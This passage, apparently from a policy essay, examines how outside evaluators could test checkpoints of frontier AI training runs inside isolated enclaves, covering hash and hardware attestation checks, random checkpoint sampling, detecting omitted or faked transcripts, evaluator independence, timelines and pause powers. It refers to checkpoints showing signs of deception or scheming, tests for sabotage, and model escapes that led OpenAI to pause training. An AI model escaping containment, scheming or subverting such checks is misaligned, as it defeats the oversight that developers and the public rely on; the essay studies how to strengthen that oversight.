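Classified results also build less public trust. Officials might tell the company only that a checkpoint had failed, not which answers were dangerous, and they might tell the public nothing. Governments have their own interests too, and an agency that wants to use a model for hacking may not object to its hacking ability. A civilian institute that publishes its methods, as UK AISI often does, would be easier to trust on that point than a military or intelligence agency.

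### Is this the real checkpoint?

A developer could give evaluators the wrong model to test, either by deliberately substituting a tamer copy or by loading the wrong file by mistake, which is probably more likely. Evaluators can use the same precautions against both.

The simplest precaution is a signed hash. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and changing a single weight in the file produces a completely different string. When the training software saves a checkpoint, it calculates the hash, which the developer signs with a secret key and sends to the evaluators. With a common method the hash is only 32 bytes, so it uses almost none of the enclave's export allowance. Before a test, staff recalculate the hash from the file they are about to use. This requires reading the whole file, which takes about 17 minutes for 2 TB at 2 GB a second. If the two hashes match,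 nobody has changed the weights since the developer signed the hash.

Each record should also include the previous record's hash and identify the checkpoint from which training continued. The developer then can't remove a record from the middle of the list without being detected, or hide that it resumed training from an earlier checkpoint.

However, a hash cannot prove that the file came from the training run. A developer could register a doctored copy in place of the real checkpoint, or leave a branch of training off the list. Evaluators could ask the developer to repeat a short stretch of training from one registered checkpoint and see whether it leads to the next. This would take computing power and access to the training data. The match would be only approximate, because large clusters don't do their arithmetic in the same order each time.

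Engineers may also convert the weights to lower precision before running the model, which changes the hash. They could convert them with a program the evaluators have examined, then register the new file.

Even if the right file is on the disk, the machine answering the questions might be using another one. Hardware attestation can help with this. Some chips contain a secret key installed by the manufacturer. When the machine starts, the chip measures the loaded software and signs a report, which can include the hash of the weights if the software calculates it. The evaluators supply a fresh random number for the report, so that the developer can't reuse an old report. They can check the signed report later on their own computer, which is useful when they are not allowed to bring one inside.

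The report should cover the instructions and other software around the model as well as its weights. Otherwise evaluators could test the right weights and still get a badly misleading result. For example, they could test them in ChatGPT's production setting, where OpenAI's models attacked far less often.

Attestation requires evaluators to trust the chip's manufacturer, and somebody has to check that the measured software does what it is supposed to do. The developer also owns the machines, and a person with physical access and enough skill may be able to extract a chip's key. A model spread over 32 accelerators needs a report that covers all of them and the links between them. Charnock and colleagues discuss related tools, including zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. They think such tools must become more efficient before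 companies can rely on them at scale.

For now, a simpler option is to have an evaluator in the room while staff load the checkpoint. The evaluator would see the calculated hash and could ask some questions before and after the main tests. This would catch ordinary mistakes but not a skilled deception.

### Choosing checkpoints at random

A developer that knows which checkpoint outsiders will test can prepare it or pick one that behaves well. Evaluators can prevent this by choosing a checkpoint at random after the developer has registered the checkpoints' hashes. If there are 100 checkpoints, they could choose one by rolling two ten-sided dice in the room. During a run, they could choose test dates the same way, provided the developer kept enough accelerators free.

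Random choice can still miss something brief. Suppose signs of deception appear in ten consecutive checkpoints out of 100 and then fade. If evaluators test ten checkpoints chosen completely at random, they have about a 33% chance of missing all ten. If they divide the run into ten equal parts and choose one checkpoint from each, the chance is at most 25%. The worst case is when the signs are split evenly between two parts, because each choice then has a one-in-two chance of missing them:

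1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

Evaluators could reduce this further by running a quick automated test on every checkpoint and longer tests on randomly chosen ones. They should also add checkpoints from just before and after major changes to the graders or tasks, since random selection may skip them. Random selection would also miss any checkpoint that the developer had forgotten to list, as OpenAI did in July.

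### Were the tests run unchanged, and are all the results there?

A developer that runs the tests itself could change the instructions, repeat attempts that went badly or leave out the worst results. Evaluators can register a hash of their test set before they hand the tests over, and have the attestation report include that hash. This also protects the developer, because the evaluators cannot change a test afterwards to get a more dramatic result.

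To prevent missing results, the evaluators could number each attempt and require an explanation for every gap. Suppose a model misbehaves in 24 of 2,400 attempts, or 1%, and the developer leaves out half of the 24. The rate falls to about 0.5%, and the remaining transcripts show no sign of the omission, but 12 numbers are missing. Some attempts will fail because a machine crashes, so the evaluators should repeat any missing attempt or count it as a bad result.

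The developer could also run an attempt several times and report only the most favorable answer. Models choose each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. If the evaluators choose the seed for each attempt, the developer can't keep trying new seeds until it gets an answer it likes. Small differences in arithmetic can still make two runs with the same seed produce different answers, so evaluators should not treat every mismatch as cheating.

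They can also check a transcript by giving it back to the registered checkpoint and calculating the probability it assigns to each token. If another model wrote the text, many tokens will likely have a low probability. This takes less time than generating the text again, because a model can process many tokens at once. If 5% of the transcripts are false, a random check of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one. If only 12 of the 2,400 are false, the chance is about 22%. Spot checks are therefore much better at exposing a substituted model than a few careful edits.

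Leaked questions are a problem even if every result is genuine, because the developer may have trained later checkpoints on them. If the evaluators chose at random which questions to hold back, they can detect this by comparing scores on the old questions and the new ones. Suppose a later checkpoint solves 60% of 150 old questions but only 40% of 150 new ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times, so the old questions have probably leaked into training and the evaluators should rely on the new ones.

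### Evaluators who depend on the developer

Technical checks cannot show whether the evaluators asked hard enough questions. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may choose gentler tests or describe bad results more mildly. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators have full editorial control, receive no payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They also wanted companies to embed evaluators from several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

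Some of the new arrangements do not meet these conditions well. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. This seems to conflict with the letter's third demand, and with Anthropic's own view that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Both firms may still do useful research, but the public should give more weight to evaluators without such ties.

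METR's ties to AI companies are mostly social. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a building with some of them. He argues that many METR staff would not count as independent by the standards of accounting. Those standards are a fair comparison for a routine audit, but few people can examine a frontier model and many of them know one another, so strict rules might exclude much of the available expertise. Using several evaluators with different ties would help more than searching for an evaluator who has no ties.

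Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to speak to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC story that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One of the dismissed employees said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders. If employees won't talk, evaluators who can see only files may never hear about the problem that worries the engineers most.

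Gyges's most important objection is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Isolation makes this worse, because an evaluator shut out of an air-gapped network loses the checkpoint, the transcripts and the tools, while one who falls out with a company can otherwise still test its public models. A contract could guarantee access until the end of the run and allow the evaluators to say publicly if the developer cuts off their access early. The evaluators should also keep hashes of the checkpoints and transcripts outside the company, so that the developer cannot alter those files unnoticed after they leave.

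## Does isolation make outside testing come too late?

The developer's own staff can start testing a checkpoint the day it is saved because they already have clearance, signed tools and workstations on the closed network. Outside evaluators may have to wait for all of these, and for someone to check everything they bring in or take out. Training usually continues in the meantime, so the evaluators' results apply to an increasingly outdated model and may arrive after the developer has decided what to do with it.

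Isolation can also delay insiders' work. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, but then had to review each job to decide whether it could safely resume. A significant number of jobs were still on hold on 18 August, and the company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". These delays affected OpenAI's own employees, on a network less isolated than the SL5 draft requires. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so a developer can prioritize tests, but outsiders benefit only if it gives their tests the same priority.

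### Delays that preparation can remove

The steps that cause the longest delays need to happen only once, and the developer can do them before the run starts because they don't require the checkpoint. The developer can vet the evaluators, test and sign their tools, screen their main test set, and copy the websites and software packages that the tests need.

This preparation may have to be repeated. The SL5 draft requires the developer to screen people again when a new role has a higher sensitivity level, so an evaluator cleared to question a model might have to wait again before fine-tuning it. An approved test set might have to return to quarantine when a better detector becomes available. A developer that tightens its security during a run may also have to approve every tool again, much as OpenAI had to recheck its research jobs.

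Other delays recur with each checkpoint. Engineers have to convert the weights so that the model can answer questions. Evaluators need some new questions, because the old ones may have leaked and the last checkpoint's answers will suggest things to follow up. Someone has to screen the new questions, and Thiergart and colleagues want people to review files that the detector flags or fails to process, as well as ambiguous ones. After the test, evaluators have to read transcripts, and security staff have to check the report before it leaves the building. The developer can shorten these delays by keeping a reviewer on call and a conversion program ready, but it cannot do the work in advance.

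### Three timelines for one checkpoint

Suppose the developer saves a checkpoint on day 45 of a 90-day run and asks outside evaluators to test it. The durations below are assumptions, in calendar days.

| Step | No isolation | Isolation, no preparation | Isolation, with preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vet the evaluators | None | 60 days | Done before the run |
| Screen the main test set, sign tools, copy software | None | 15 days, during vetting | Done before the run |
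| Convert the checkpoint and screen new questions | 1 day (conversion only) | During vetting | 2 days |
| Run the tests and improve elicitation | 14 days | 17 days | 17 days |
| Read transcripts and write the report | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Clear the report to leave, so that colleagues outside can review it | None | 2 days | 2 days |
| **Final report** | **Day 65** | **Day 129** | **Day 71** |

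Without isolation, the evaluators report with 25 days of training left. With isolation and good preparation, they report six days later. Screening new questions takes one of the extra days, and clearing the report takes two. The other three allow for repairing broken tools, which takes longer in a sealed room. The delay slightly raises the safety margin the developer needs, from about 8.7 to 9.5.

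Without preparation, the report arrives more than five weeks after the run ends. Vetting causes most of this delay. The 60 days allowed for vetting are a guess, and it would probably take longer for evaluators who needed US government clearances. With the other durations unchanged, the developer would have to complete the vetting in 21 days for the report to arrive by the last day of training.

Instead of waiting for full vetting, the developer could let the evaluators in under escort, with an employee typing for them. The longest wait would then be the 15 days of screening, signing and copying. If the typing added five days to the tests, the report would arrive on day 89. That is 40 days earlier than day 129, but it would leave only one day to change the training.

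Even these timelines may leave too little time for testing. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they usually lack time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. Under the EU Code of Practice, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. Allowing four weeks for testing and reading would delay the report by nine days, from day 65 to day 74 without isolation and from day 71 to day 80 in the prepared timeline.

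Preparation also does little to help evaluators test checkpoints from the end of a run. If a report takes 26 days, evaluators can finish before training ends only if the checkpoint was saved by day 64. Even without isolation, the cut-off is day 70. Reinforcement learning is the phase that most needs thorough outside testing, but if it takes up only the last few weeks, evaluators won't have time to test any of its checkpoints thoroughly unless the developer pauses training. There would still be time for automated tests, which take a few days.

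### Testing while training continues

A late result need not delay the model's release. Apollo Research points out that testing the final model delays its release for as long as the test takes, while testing an earlier checkpoint can happen alongside training, so it expects assessments during training not to slow releases. While this kind of testing is new, Apollo thinks it probably makes sense not to tie it to the release schedule, because most of the value would come from learning how to do it.

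This assumes that nobody has to wait for the results. If a developer needs a result before it can continue training, the test can delay the release again. OpenAI acknowledged in November that its new safety cases and its demand for stronger evidence of alignment during training "slow the pace of model releases". Apollo is probably right that early outside tests can cause little delay, but that depends on letting the run continue without them.

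Continuing to train while waiting for the test results is often reasonable. If the report on day 71 is bad, the developer can go back to the day-45 checkpoint and lose 26 days of training, which would cost about $281 million at roughly $10.8 million a day for the cluster. Pausing for those 26 days would cost the same amount even when the result was good. If one test in ten gave a bad result, continuing to train would cost an average of $28 million per test. The risk is that a dangerous model would keep learning for 26 days before the outside testers reported.

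How much the wait matters depends on what the evaluators are looking for. A saved checkpoint does not change, so if the day-45 file contains readable signs of scheming, they will still be there on day 129. An estimate of hacking ability goes out of date much faster. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar problem with pre-release testing, where a model may change so much during 20 business days that the version evaluators tested is too different from the one the company deploys.

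### How much time a working air gap buys

Isolation also reduces the harm that a dangerous checkpoint can do while the evaluators are working. If nobody can steal the weights and the model cannot reach outside computers, a warning that the model could help an outsider build a weapon only has to arrive before the weights leave the enclave. If the developer releases the model on day 150, 60 days after training ends, even unprepared evaluators would report in time, on day 129. They would get clearance on day 105, after training had ended, so they would do better to test the finished model and use the day-45 checkpoint for comparison.

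This reply assumes that the air gap works and that the model does nothing important inside it. The second assumption is doubtful for the companies most likely to want SL5. Thiergart and colleagues describe a primary use case as a company close to fully automating its AI research, whose models are worth more for that research than for serving customers. Such a company would want to use the model inside the boundary as soon as training ended, and might use a late checkpoint before then. Tests for sabotage and deception would have to produce results by about day 90. Prepared evaluators could meet that deadline, at least for a checkpoint from the middle of the run, but unprepared ones would miss it by more than five weeks.

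Evaluators who stay inside for the whole run could avoid much of the delay. They would go through vetting once, they could ask an engineer about a strange result on the same day, and they could warn the developer before writing a full report. They could also investigate more than a visitor could. Mowshowitz quotes four claims that Apollo's team at OpenAI will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
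- Strong evaluations do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

A visitor who could only question a checkpoint would learn little about the training incentives or about what had happened during internal use.

A resident team helps with timing only if the developer clears it in advance and the team can take a concern straight to someone who can act on it. Apollo will publish two reports from its four-month project, which is longer than the 90-day run in the example. So the public could easily learn of a problem after a run had ended, even if the developer had heard about it in the first week.

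### How OpenAI stopped and restarted its training

A test result that arrives in time is useful only if the developer is willing to stop training. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. The first pause, after the July break-in, lasted two weeks for its latest models intended for release, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the largest planned reinforcement-learning runs were still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted its large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

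OpenAI paused again after the escape of 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. Before training restarted, staff fixed the flaws that the company's own agents had found and improved the monitoring and shutdown systems. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI publicly announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks later.

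This is good evidence that a frontier developer can pause and restart its most important runs. It is weaker evidence that an outside test could make a developer pause, because both pauses followed real escapes. OpenAI's accounts describe internal requirements for restarting, and neither restart appears to have depended on an outside evaluator's result.

The pauses were also shorter than a thorough outside test. If prepared evaluators had received a checkpoint on the first day of the September pause and taken 26 days, they would have reported 15 days after training resumed. For the two-week pause, they would have reported 12 days after it resumed. A developer that wants an outside opinion before restarting must therefore wait longer than OpenAI did or accept a narrower test, perhaps one limited to the behaviour that caused the pause.

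Stopping alone can put a company behind its competitors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. The difference could have put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to go public. The government does not seem to have forced OpenAI to slow down. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that the company had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

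### Bringing outside tests forward

Naming the evaluators before the run starts would save the most time. To have them ready on day 45, the developer has to begin vetting at least 15 days before the run if vetting takes 60 days, and more than seven months before if it takes nine months. The developer should clear more people than it expects to need, since some will leave or fail the vetting, and it can invite the same people back for the next run. Early clearance doesn't give evaluators the power to stop training. If they raise a false alarm, the developer loses only the time its staff spend investigating, unless it decides to pause the run.

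The developer could also reserve test slots, with accelerators, escorts and file reviewers available. It should tie the slots to stages of training rather than dates, because training schedules slip. Evaluators booked to test OpenAI's largest run in early August would have found it on hold. Only the developer could stop the run after a bad result in a reserved slot, and a false alarm would again waste mostly staff time. An unused week-long slot would waste about $0.5 million of accelerator time, unless the developer used that time for its own work.

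Testing only in fixed slots can miss a sudden change. To catch one, the developer could run cheap automated tests every three days and call in the evaluators when a score jumped. If each of 30 such tests had a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one during the run would be about 45%. If an alarm only brought in evaluators who already had clearance, each false alarm would cost about $0.5 million in accelerator time, plus the evaluators' work. If an alarm stopped the run until the evaluators reported, each false alarm would cost up to $281 million.

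Repeating the automated test before stopping anything would cut the chance of a false alarm during the run to about 1%, if the two results were independent. However, a fault in the test itself could produce the same wrong result twice. The developer would also control the scores, so it should send them to the evaluators automatically rather than let its staff choose which to report.

OpenAI already uses a trigger of this kind for individual activities, though not for whole checkpoints. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A false alarm should cause little disruption because pausing one activity does not stop the whole run. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used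 by the models it watches.

A developer could apply the same rule, with a longer deadline, to checkpoint scores. For example, if nobody had explained an alarming score within three days, the person in charge of the run would have to pause it. This would prevent a repeat of June, when OpenAI staff advised letting the hacking evaluation continue after an alert.

### Hold points and the power to stop

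A hold point is a stage that training may not pass without a satisfactory test result. Without hold points, a slow security office delays only the evaluators. If training has to wait for the result, each extra day of vetting or screening also delays the developer, who then has a good reason to prepare. The developer also has a reason to press the evaluators for quick approval, so the two sides should agree on a minimum testing time before the run starts.

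The developer could save the checkpoint on day 45, keep training, and begin the hold on day 71 only if no satisfactory report had arrived. If the evaluators kept to the prepared timeline and the result was good, training would continue without a pause. A developer that had prepared nothing would have to wait from day 71 to day 129. That would cost about $626 million if the whole cluster stood idle, or less if the developer could use the accelerators for other work.

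Allowing 26 more days of training requires a larger safety margin than stopping at once. A shorter period would be safer in reinforcement learning, where an ability or tendency can change quickly. The developer could let training continue for only a few days while evaluators ran automated tests, then pause it until the longer tests were finished if the automated results were worrying.

OpenAI's current policy similarly requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before release. But these hold points come too late to change the training that produced the model. The safety cases that OpenAI proposed in September would act as hold points during reinforcement learning. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as safety cases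 in aviation. An outside test result could be a required part of each run's documentation.

The company would still decide whether the documentation was good enough. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions about safeguards, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI has promised to respond to unacceptable safety risks, including by slowing or stopping development, but it decides which risks are unacceptable. No public agreement appears to give an outside evaluator the power to stop a run.

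A full veto would be hard to arrange, because a mistaken verdict could cost the developer hundreds of millions of dollars and a small non-profit could not cover the loss. A regulator would be better placed to order a long pause, since a law could define its powers and let the developer appeal. But the regulator would need staff who could judge the evidence quickly.

Until such a law exists, a contract could let evaluators impose a single pause of up to three days. The board committee would have to examine their evidence during the pause and give written reasons if it decided to continue training. A false alarm would cost at most about $32 million in idle accelerators. Three days would not be enough to repeat a thorough test, but the committee could hear directly from the evaluators before training resumed.
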